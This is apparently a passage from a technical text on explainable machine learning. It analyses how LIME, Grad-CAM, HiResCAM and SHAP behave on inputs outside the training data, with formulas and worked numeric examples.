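The kernel width is hard to choose. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) notes that a very wide kernel makes the surrogate summarise the whole model, which fails if the model is complicated. With a very narrow kernel, only samples that fall in the same bins as the input have any weight, so the surrogate is a constant and gives no information about any feature. Between these extremes, the explanation may depend on the width. For a model trained on a wine dataset, their other paper shows a coefficient changing sign as the width varies, so the same feature value would count for the prediction at one width and against it at another.

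Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* that the spread of the samples also matters. They built artificial data with eight features, in which a decision tree divided the inputs into six regions and three features determined the label in each region. They trained a random forest on these data, and LIME's explanations of it mostly listed the features that separated the regions. When they drew the samples in one region from a distribution with a tenth of the usual standard deviation, LIME picked out the three features that determined the label there.

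### What the coefficients measure

The main theorem in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the values that the coefficients settle on when there are many samples. With a wide kernel and $p$ bins per feature, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid b_j = b_j^\star] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Big)$$

where $b_j$ is the sample's bin for that feature and $b_j^\star$ is the input's bin. This equals the model's average output over samples in the input's bin minus its average output over samples in the other bins. If the model simply adds up separate effects of the features, the result is the same at any kernel width.

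The theorem implies that when the model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature, and that features a model ignores get a coefficient of zero. But the constant of proportionality depends on the bins and can be zero. In an experiment with a linear model of ten features and an input near the middle of the data, Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five. All ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero because the average of the middle bin was almost equal to the average of the rest.

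The most important consequence for unfamiliar inputs is that the formula depends on the input only through its bins. Two inputs in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on the wine data when they drew a new point from the same bins as one of the wines and could not distinguish the two explanations. An explanation from default tabular LIME therefore describes a box of inputs. With quartile bins, the box's range for each feature covers a quarter of the training data on average, and two inputs at opposite ends of the box may be quite different.

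Garreau and von Luxburg state that the theorem applies only to inputs within the training range of every feature, and they leave other inputs to future work. LIME's treatment of those other inputs depends on how its code assigns them to bins.

### An input of 60 and an input of 5,000

Suppose a classifier uses one feature, with training values from 0 to 90 and quartiles at 15, 30 and 45. The average output over the perturbed samples in each bin is as follows:

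| Bin | 0 to 15 | 15 to 30 | 30 to 45 | above 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Each bin gets a quarter of the samples, so the overall average is 0.3625. For an input of 60, the formula gives

$$\beta = \frac{4}{3} \times (0.70 - 0.3625) = 0.45$$

which is also 0.70 minus 0.25, the average of the other three bins. LIME displays this as a bar of length 0.45 with the label "> 45.00" after the feature's name.

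Suppose the input is 5,000, perhaps because someone entered the value in the wrong unit, and the model's output there is 0.02. The public code finds the bin by comparing the value with the three quartiles. Anything above the third quartile goes into the top bin, however large, and anything below the first goes into the bottom bin. The input of 5,000 therefore gets the label "> 45.00", which is true. Its samples in the top bin still run only from 45 to 90, because the training data end at 90.

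The code includes the input itself as the first of the 5,000 samples, with a weight of 1, so the output of 0.02 is part of the fit. But the input is one of about 1,250 samples in the top bin, and the others have an average output of 0.70. It therefore lowers the bin's average by only 0.68/1,250, or about 0.0005, and the coefficient is still 0.45.

So the two inputs get the same explanation, and for 5,000 it is wrong about the model. A user would read that a value above 45 raises the probability considerably, but the model gives the input with a value of 5,000 a probability of only 0.02. The display also shows this probability, and an attentive user might wonder how it fits with a large positive bar. With 20 features, though, the user might naturally assume that the other features had pulled the probability down.

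### By-products that could warn the user

Besides the coefficients, LIME returns the surrogate's prediction for the input and a fidelity score. Repeating the run shows how much the coefficients vary. Any of these three could in principle reveal a problem at 5,000.

The table below compares three cases, assuming for simple arithmetic that the model's output is constant within each bin. The last row is for a model whose output stays at 0.70 beyond the training range instead of falling to 0.02.

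| Input | Model's output | Surrogate's prediction | Gap | $R^2$ | Typical variation of the coefficient between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.002 |
| 5,000, output falls | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.855 | 0.002 |
| 5,000, output flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.002 |

Only the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's clearly separates the second case from the first. LIME already computes both predictions, so comparing them takes no extra work. The public code prints them side by side if the user turns on the "verbose" option, which is off by default. The standard display shows the class probabilities, the bars and the raw feature values, but not the surrogate's prediction or the fidelity score, although Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested showing users an estimate of the explanation's faithfulness. Someone who knows that the feature normally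 stays under 90 could still notice the 5,000 among the raw values.

Familiar inputs can also have a gap, because the surrogate makes the same prediction throughout a bin, while most models' outputs vary within it. If the output rises steadily from 0.50 at 45 to 0.90 at 90, a familiar input of 46 has a gap of about 0.20. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, in their simplified version of tabular LIME, the surrogate's error at the input doesn't generally shrink to zero. To use the gap as a warning, a developer would first have to measure how large it usually is for familiar inputs.

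There may also be no gap when the input is far outside the range, as in the table's last row. Decision trees and random forests normally behave this way. A tree sorts inputs with thresholds such as "above 60", which it places among the training values, so inputs of 90 and 5,000 pass through the same branches and get the same output. The surrogate then matches the model perfectly, even though the model had no training data there.

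### Why the fidelity score barely moves

The fidelity score measures agreement over all 5,000 samples. For both inputs, 4,999 of these come from the same distribution, and the other is the input itself. The error of 0.68 on that one sample reduces $R^2$ by only 0.003, and a single sample can never add much more error than that because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

Regression is different because the model's output may have no upper limit. Suppose the output equals the input, with the same bins as before and the sampled values spread evenly within each bin. For an input of 60, $R^2$ is about 0.75. For an input of 5,000, the model outputs 5,000 while the surrogate predicts about 71, and this one error is so large that $R^2$ drops to about 0.06. A user who looked up the score would have good reason to be suspicious, but could conclude only that the surrogate fails at this input. The model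 itself might be extrapolating correctly, as it would if the true relation were this straight line. A score based only on newly drawn samples, excluding the input, would not drop at all.

Low fidelity is also common on familiar inputs, which makes it a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared LIME with two variants at the default kernel width, using three kinds of classifier on datasets about diabetes and wine. LIME's surrogates had larger and more variable errors than those of either variant. A low fidelity score may just mean that a straight line fits a curved model poorly.

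### Variation between runs

Because LIME's samples are random, two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. *ABLE* (2025) treats fidelity and stability as the two properties a useful local explanation needs. It defines a stable explanation as one that changes little with a new random seed or a little noise in the input. If explanations of unfamiliar inputs are less stable, a user could discover this by running LIME several times.

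With default tabular LIME, there is little reason to expect the coefficient to vary more between runs when the input is unfamiliar. The variation depends on the number of samples and on how much the model's outputs differ across the sampled region. That region is the same for an input of 5,000 as for an input of 60, so the coefficient varies by about 0.002 in both cases. Taking more samples reduces the variation for both inputs but doesn't bring any of the samples closer to 5,000.

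Explanations of familiar inputs can be unstable too. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region of their artificial data and found that different runs could select different features, although the points came from the same source as the training data. They also tested LIME on a newsgroup classifier that was right on 92% of test messages. For one message, LIME selected the same relevant words in every run, but for another, the words it selected were mostly uninformative. By contrast, with a random forest trained to imitate a commercial system for predicting reoffending, the important features were consistent between runs and between the two defendants they examined.

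*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports that, in the energy sector, LIME's explanations for fault detection were very consistent over repeated runs. Its explanations of a neural network's energy predictions varied more for cases near the boundary between building types. This fits the idea that instability reflects how complicated the model is in the sampled region, which may be unrelated to how much training data there was.

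Stable explanations can also be consistently wrong. In some regions of Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, LIME kept selecting the features that separated the regions from one another and missed the ones that determined the label. The explanation of the 5,000 input is another example, since every run gives about 0.45.

### Sampling closer to the input

One remedy is to sample near the input instead of across the training range. *ABLE* lists several variants of LIME that improve the sampling, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME. For small datasets, where random samples may not form a meaningful neighbourhood, *ITL-LIME* (2025) adds real examples from a related dataset. If the user turns off the bins, LIME's public code can also draw values from a Gaussian centred on the input, with the standard deviation of the training data.

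With a standard deviation of 25, nearly all of the samples for the input of 5,000 would then lie between 4,925 and 5,075. If the model's output is about 0.02 throughout that interval, the surrogate will also predict about 0.02, with a coefficient near zero. This describes the model at 5,000 far better than the original 0.45. But the gap of 0.68, the only by-product that had clearly indicated a problem, has also disappeared, and the user still gets no indication that all of the queries were outside the range of the training data.

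The explanation does change visibly if the user turns off the bins but leaves the sampling centred on the training average. The input of 5,000 is then about 200 standard deviations from the other samples, and their weights are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The surrogate has only the input itself to fit, so the coefficient is zero. A user might notice if every bar vanished at once, but with one feature, a zero could equally mean that the model ignores it.

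For tables, a much simpler warning is possible with information the code already stores. It keeps the smallest and largest training value of each feature in order to truncate the samples, and comparing the input with these limits would flag the 5,000, whatever the model's output. This check would only catch values outside a feature's range, so it would miss the 50-year-old patient, who was within the range of each feature but outside the convex hull. The text and image versions of LIME have no stored training data to compare the input with.

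## Grad-CAM and gradient maps: how they are computed and what they discard

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM are computed from the network's internal values for a single image. They need no altered copies of that image, so they avoid LIME's problem of sampling in the wrong place. However, the usual heatmap shows only which parts of the image count most for a class. It leaves out how strong the evidence is overall and whether anything counts against the class. Neither method compares the image with the training data.

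### Feature maps and gradients

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the results. The sums for one filter form a feature map. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger patterns, such as parts of an object. The head, the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, turns the final maps into class scores.

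A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into a score. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. If the pneumonia score has a slope of 3 for one pixel, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which makes gradient methods much faster than LIME.

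### Plain gradient maps

The simplest gradient map gives each pixel its slope for the class score:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of each slope, using the largest value across the three colour channels. The map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the method with a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is the pair of weights. If the weights are 0.5 and 2 and the inputs are 10 and 1, the first input contributes 5 to the score and the second contributes 2, but the gradient ranks the second higher. This model's gradient is also the same for every input, familiar or not.

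Deep networks are not linear, and their gradient maps do change with the input, often erratically. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show why with a model that has a single layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the change in the gradient map is at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

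The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends, so the limit on how much the map can change is looser for models with strong curvature or large weights.

The Training method also affects how scattered a map is. Bhusal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when the input is changed slightly to mislead it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training concentrated the map on fewer pixels, raising a sparsity index from 0.49 to 0.68. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91% to 81% and made the maps less stable relative to the network's output. The maps were measured on test images that all the models classified correctly, so scattered, noisy maps are common even when the input is familiar and the prediction is right.

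### Grad-CAM's two formulas

Grad-CAM computes gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps instead of the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because it responds to complex patterns while still retaining where they occur. Heatmaps from earlier layers located objects less well.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before softmax. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average slope of the score over the map's $Z$ cells:

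$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the maps together with these weights and applies a ReLU to the sum:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes every cell that, on balance, counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only positive influences, and they found that negative cells often belonged to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the error rate in an object-localization test rose from 60% to 75%.

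To produce the picture, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values as weighted averages of the nearest cells. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and assigns colours, so the highest value always gets the strongest colour.

### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces two feature maps of four cells each:

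$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head averages each map, a step called global average pooling. It then multiplies the averages, 1 and 0.5, by weights of 1 and −1 and adds the results, so the score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Raising any cell of the first map by 1 raises its average by 1/4 and therefore the score by 1/4. Raising any cell of the second map by 1 lowers the score by 1/4. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 1/4 and −1/4, and the weighted sum is

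$$\tfrac14 A^1 - \tfrac14 A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four cells add up to 0.5, which is the score, so at this stage the map fully accounts for how the head computed the score from the features. The ReLU then replaces the −0.5 with zero, and the heatmap highlights only the top-left cell.

The table shows the results of multiplying all the feature values by 10 or by 0.1. It includes the probability from a sigmoid, the function $1/(1+e^{-y})$ that turns a single score $y$ into a probability.

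| Features multiplied by | Score | Probability | Highest cell before rescaling | Heatmap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.1 | top left 1, others 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1 | top left 1, others 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 10 | top left 1, others 0 |

A Grad-CAM heatmap can be identical whether the model is nearly undecided or nearly certain. With a single linear layer as the head, the weights depend only on the head, so multiplying the features by a positive number $c$ multiplies the whole map by $c$, and rescaling the map cancels that factor. In heads with several layers, the gradients may change as well, so the maps may not match exactly, but rescaling still sets the strongest cell to 1.

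### What the finished heatmap leaves out

Only the rescaling step removes the overall strength of the evidence, and a developer could keep that information. Selvaraju and colleagues used it in one experiment. They made a map for each of a network's five highest-ranked classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. When they counted correct rejections as successes, Grad-CAM scored 71% and an earlier method, c-MWP, scored 60%. The unscaled maximum therefore contains some information about whether an object is present. To use it as a sign of unfamiliarity, a developer would need to know its usual range on familiar images. Some OOD detectors do use statistics of the same gradients in this way.

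The ReLU discards negative evidence. In the example, the bottom-right cell halved the score, but the heatmap doesn't show this. If that cell held 8 instead of 2, the second average would be 2, the score would be −1 and the probability 27%, but the heatmap for the class would still be the same, with a bright top-left cell. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to make a second map of the evidence against the class, which here would highlight the bottom-right cell. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) proposes maps that keep both kinds of evidence and tests them by deleting image patches in order of importance. Its faithfulness score was slightly higher than that of the best other method on ImageNet (0.382 against 0.369). The gain was larger on images containing two classes (0.463 against 0.427), where one object can count against the other.

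Grad-CAM also has no way to show "none of these classes". Softmax compares the listed classes only with one another, so scores of −1, −3 and −4 for dog, cat and horse give the dog the same 84% as the earlier scores of 4, 2 and 1. The heatmap for dog would reach full brightness in both cases, as long as at least one cell counted in the dog's favour. If no cell did, the map would be blank, which is the closest Grad-CAM comes to showing that nothing in the image matches.

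A map can look convincing even when the network assigns almost no probability to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it an airliner with over 99.99% probability. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to about $10^{-16}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the cat. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such tampering, which is fair because the photograph still contained a cat. But it also means that a map can highlight the right object at almost any class probability.

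Neither formula compares the input with training examples, and the training data affect the map only through the network's weights. The calculation is the same whether a top-left feature of 40 is typical of the training images or ten times higher than in any of them. For the four-year-old's X-ray, Grad-CAM would combine the network's features and stretch the result to full brightness, whether those features matched the adult training images strongly or only faintly.

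### Far from the training data

For one common type of network, mathematicians can work out what happens to gradient maps as an input moves away from the data. A network built from convolutions, weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. As long as no ReLU switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and in each one the scores are

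$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are fixed for that region. Row $k$ of $V$ is the gradient of the score for class $k$, so every input in a region has the same gradient map.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input by an increasingly large number $t$, which moves it outward along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there, and from then on the gradient is constant.

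The confidence, meaning the highest class probability, keeps changing. In the last region, the difference between the scores for classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$f_k(tx) - f_l(tx) = t\,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_k - a_l$$

where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are the rows of $V$ for the two classes. For almost any direction, one class has the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to $t$. Softmax then pushes its probability towards 1. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

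A tiny network with two inputs shows both effects. Its score for a class is

$$y = 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.4\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 3)$$

and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Suppose that both inputs were between 0 and 5 throughout the training data.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Within the training range | Score | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | 1.5 | 82% | (0.5, 0.5) |
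| (4, 4) | yes | 3.1 | 96% | (0.1, 0.5) |
| (10, 10) | no | 6.7 | 99.9% | (0.1, 0.5) |
| (100, 100) | no | 60.7 | almost exactly 100% | (0.1, 0.5) |

The second ReLU switches on when $x_1$ passes 3, and no ReLU switches after that. The gradient map is therefore the same for (100, 100) as for the familiar input (4, 4), but the probability is higher. A user who took the matching map and the higher probability as signs of reliability would trust the model more at (100, 100), where it had no data, than at (4, 4).

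Grad-CAM behaves in much the same way. In the last region, its weights are constant, and each feature value is also a linear function of $t$. The terms that grow with $t$ soon dominate the weighted sum, and rescaling removes the growth, so the heatmap normally settles into a fixed pattern. The values in the unscaled map would keep growing, which could have served as a warning.

Some models become less confident as inputs move away from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores sum contributions that fade with distance from each training point, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. The gradients of such a network also shrink towards zero, which would be a clear warning on an unscaled map, but rescaling would display even these tiny values at full brightness.

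Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. They tested the effect by multiplying random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, but after they forced the pixel values back into the allowed range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. Without scaling, its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise.

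They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, which brought average confidence there down to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Scaling could still produce 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose to 45.3.

A child's X-ray has valid pixel values and is far less extreme than scaled noise, so the theorem doesn't predict what its gradient map will look like. But the theorem does imply that, for a ReLU network, no rule based only on the gradient map can identify every input that is far from the data, because some of those inputs have exactly the same map as inputs much closer to the data.

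### The randomisation test

Researchers disagree about whether Grad-CAM describes the model accurately.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. In the model test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input, and checked whether the map changed. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay much the same in these comparisons, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

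Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper variant, to study VGG-16's mistakes. Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. A person could easily mistake this outline of the object for an explanation.

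The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition. Failing it is a good reason to reject a method, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it highlights the right places. Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear-cut because, by one measure of image similarity, SSIM, its maps before and after randomisation stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

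Binder, Weber and colleagues go further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), arguing that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods at all. They prove that maps of random noise get nearly the best possible scores, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity. Plain gradients may therefore do well partly because they are noisy. Randomising the later layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, that patch stays irrelevant, and an accurate map should still leave it blank. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in that test.

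The randomisation test has a more basic limitation for unfamiliar inputs, because it changes the model and keeps the input the same. A user who wants to spot extrapolation has one model and changing inputs. The gradient of a linear model passes the test, since new weights give a new map, but the map is identical for every input and so can't show whether an input is unfamiliar.

### Credit for regions the model ignored

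The main objection to Grad-CAM's accuracy concerns the averaging in its first formula. A network's head may treat the same feature differently depending on where it occurs, and a single average weight erases the difference. Suppose there is one feature map, and the head multiplies each cell by its own weight:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

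The score is 4, and all of it comes from the bottom-right cell. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM's map is identical to the feature map. Its strongest colour is in the top-left cell, which had no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid this by multiplying each feature value by its own slope before adding the maps together:

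$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives 4 in the bottom-right cell and zero elsewhere. Draelos and Carin prove that for any network whose head is a single weighted sum, the HiResCAM map shows exactly how much each cell added to the score, apart from a constant. If the head first averages each map, as in ResNet, DenseNet and the first worked example, every cell of a map has the same slope, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps. For heads with several layers, neither method has this guarantee.

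To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to remove the averaging step. In these modified networks, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every class of object. Crowd workers who saw both methods' maps side by side still judged the less accurate Grad-CAM maps to be more focused on the object for most classes. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

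The error can also make a sound model look faulty. In one chest CT scan, the Grad-CAM map for a lung abnormality highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs. A doctor who treats highlights in unexpected places as a sign of unfamiliar anatomy might therefore be reacting to an artefact of the averaging.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau reported a more direct test in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025). They trained a version of VGG-16 with the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps permanently disconnected from the head. Each remaining cell draws on a wide area of the image, so only the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the network's output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network with all rows connected.

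Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. They measured how much of each heatmap fell in the invisible part by dividing the Euclidean norm of that part by the norm of the whole map. A perfect method would score zero, and a uniformly coloured map about 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22% on both of their datasets, and HiResCAM scored zero. They also proved that in a simple untrained network with enough filters, Grad-CAM gives positive values on average wherever the features are active, including areas the head ignores.

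This shows that Grad-CAM can highlight something that had no influence on the prediction. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary networks, because the disconnection was artificial and this particular error doesn't occur in networks with an averaging head. HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the cells of the last feature maps. Each cell depends on a wide area of the image, so a bright cell doesn't mean that the network used only the pixels beneath it. HiResCAM also shares Grad-CAM's other omissions once the software has removed the negative values and rescaled the map.

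### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. Its layers use self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of the others. In the standard design, an extra class token collects the information used for the prediction. Self-attention isn't piecewise linear, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't cover these models.

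To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, developers usually drop the class token, arrange the other tokens in a grid that matches the patches, and treat each position in the tokens' lists as a feature map. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identify six places in each transformer block where a developer could take the values, and the heatmap's meaning depends on which one is chosen. They examined 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers and found that most did not fully describe how they had applied it.

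One common choice is to take the tokens just after a normalisation step, which standardises the numbers within each token. This removes differences in the tokens' overall size, so some information about the strength of the features is lost before Grad-CAM begins. Location is also less certain because, as Wall and colleagues note, repeated self-attention mixes information across the whole image. By the later layers, the token for the lower right lung may carry information from anywhere in the X-ray.

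Displaying the raw attention weights instead gives only a partial view of how information flows, and the weights may not match importance, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM, on eight networks, some convolutional and some transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best on most of the networks in a standard test that compares heatmaps with a box drawn around the object. Testing with exact outlines instead showed that much of this advantage came from how easy the box test was. On transformers that use attention across the whole image, the two methods' maps were also not very robust to small changes in the input. Attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers, was stable but located objects poorly.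 Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings of methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. A hospital that had validated its heatmaps on a convolutional X-ray model would therefore have to validate them again after switching to a transformer.

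## Explanations that question the model on unnatural inputs

The explanation of a familiar input can still depend on unfamiliar ones. Grad-CAM and plain gradients need only the original image, but LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also run the model on altered versions of the input, many of which resemble nothing in the training data. The explanation then mixes the model's behaviour on familiar inputs with its extrapolation to unfamiliar ones, and the usual display doesn't distinguish between them.

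### How the unnatural inputs arise

For images, the problem comes from what fills the missing patches. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) applied LIME to a network that classifies hair colour in celebrity portraits. Painting the missing patches black shifted the network's predictions strongly towards black hair. A patch of blond hair could then get a high coefficient for "blond" partly because the network responds to the black paint that replaces it as it does to black hair.

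In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label "ibex" when a fill value replaces all the others. With each of four fill values, the set they found contained no part of the animal. The network labels these mostly blank pictures "ibex", but that hardly explains why it gave the original photograph the same label.

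In tabular data, the unnatural inputs are impossible combinations of feature values. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are men and 5% of all patients are pregnant. If a method draws each feature independently, as default tabular LIME does, on average 2.5% of its samples will be pregnant men, the same share as pregnant women. Independent draws of age and height can also produce toddlers who are two metres tall.

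Statisticians know the problem from permutation importance, a global method that shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention shuffled datasets that contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) reports that such shuffling can vastly exaggerate the importance of correlated features. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for importance scores that this shuffling makes unreliable.

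Borgonovo and colleagues argue that SHAP has the same weakness. SHAP requires the model's output when only some features are known, and it usually fills in the rest with values from other records. To measure the contribution of a toddler's age, it may combine that age with an adult's height.

Integrated Gradients produces unnatural inputs along its path. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

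$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the baseline is a black image, the point at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the original photograph at a tenth of its brightness. If a network's score rises from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the path and then stays at 1, the entire attribution comes from almost black pictures, although the network may never have trained on any so dark. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so their total also depends on the network's output for a completely black image.

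### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

Freiesleben and König list this reliance on extrapolation among the misconceptions of explanation research. They accept that an explanation method has to query the model, but object to queries away from the data, where equally good models can disagree. The model may return an output for such a query, but they argue that it isn't useful.

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the model as it is, including its behaviour on impossible inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examine the choice for SHAP, which can handle unknown features in two ways. Let $S$ be the set of known features. The interventional version fills in the others without regard to the known values, while the observational version averages over cases that share those values:

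$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ is the known part of the input and $X_{\bar S}$ is the rest, with values drawn at random. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another.

A small example shows what depends on the choice. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of toddlers, who are all short, and adults, who are all tall. Three models predict the risk of a disease, and each gives every adult 0.6 and every toddler 0.2, so the average is 0.4. With two features, SHAP's attribution for age is

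$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{age}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{age, height}) - v(\text{height})\big]$$

For an adult, the results are as follows:

| Model | Output for a tall toddler | Output for a short adult | Interventional (age, height) | Observational (age, height) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only age | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20, 0 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Uses only height | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10 |
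| Erratic away from the data | 1.0 | 0 | −0.15, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.10 |

The erratic model supports Freiesleben and König's complaint. In its interventional explanation, being an adult appears to lower the risk, although the model gives every adult in the data a higher risk than every toddler. The negative number comes entirely from the model's outputs for people who don't occur in the data.

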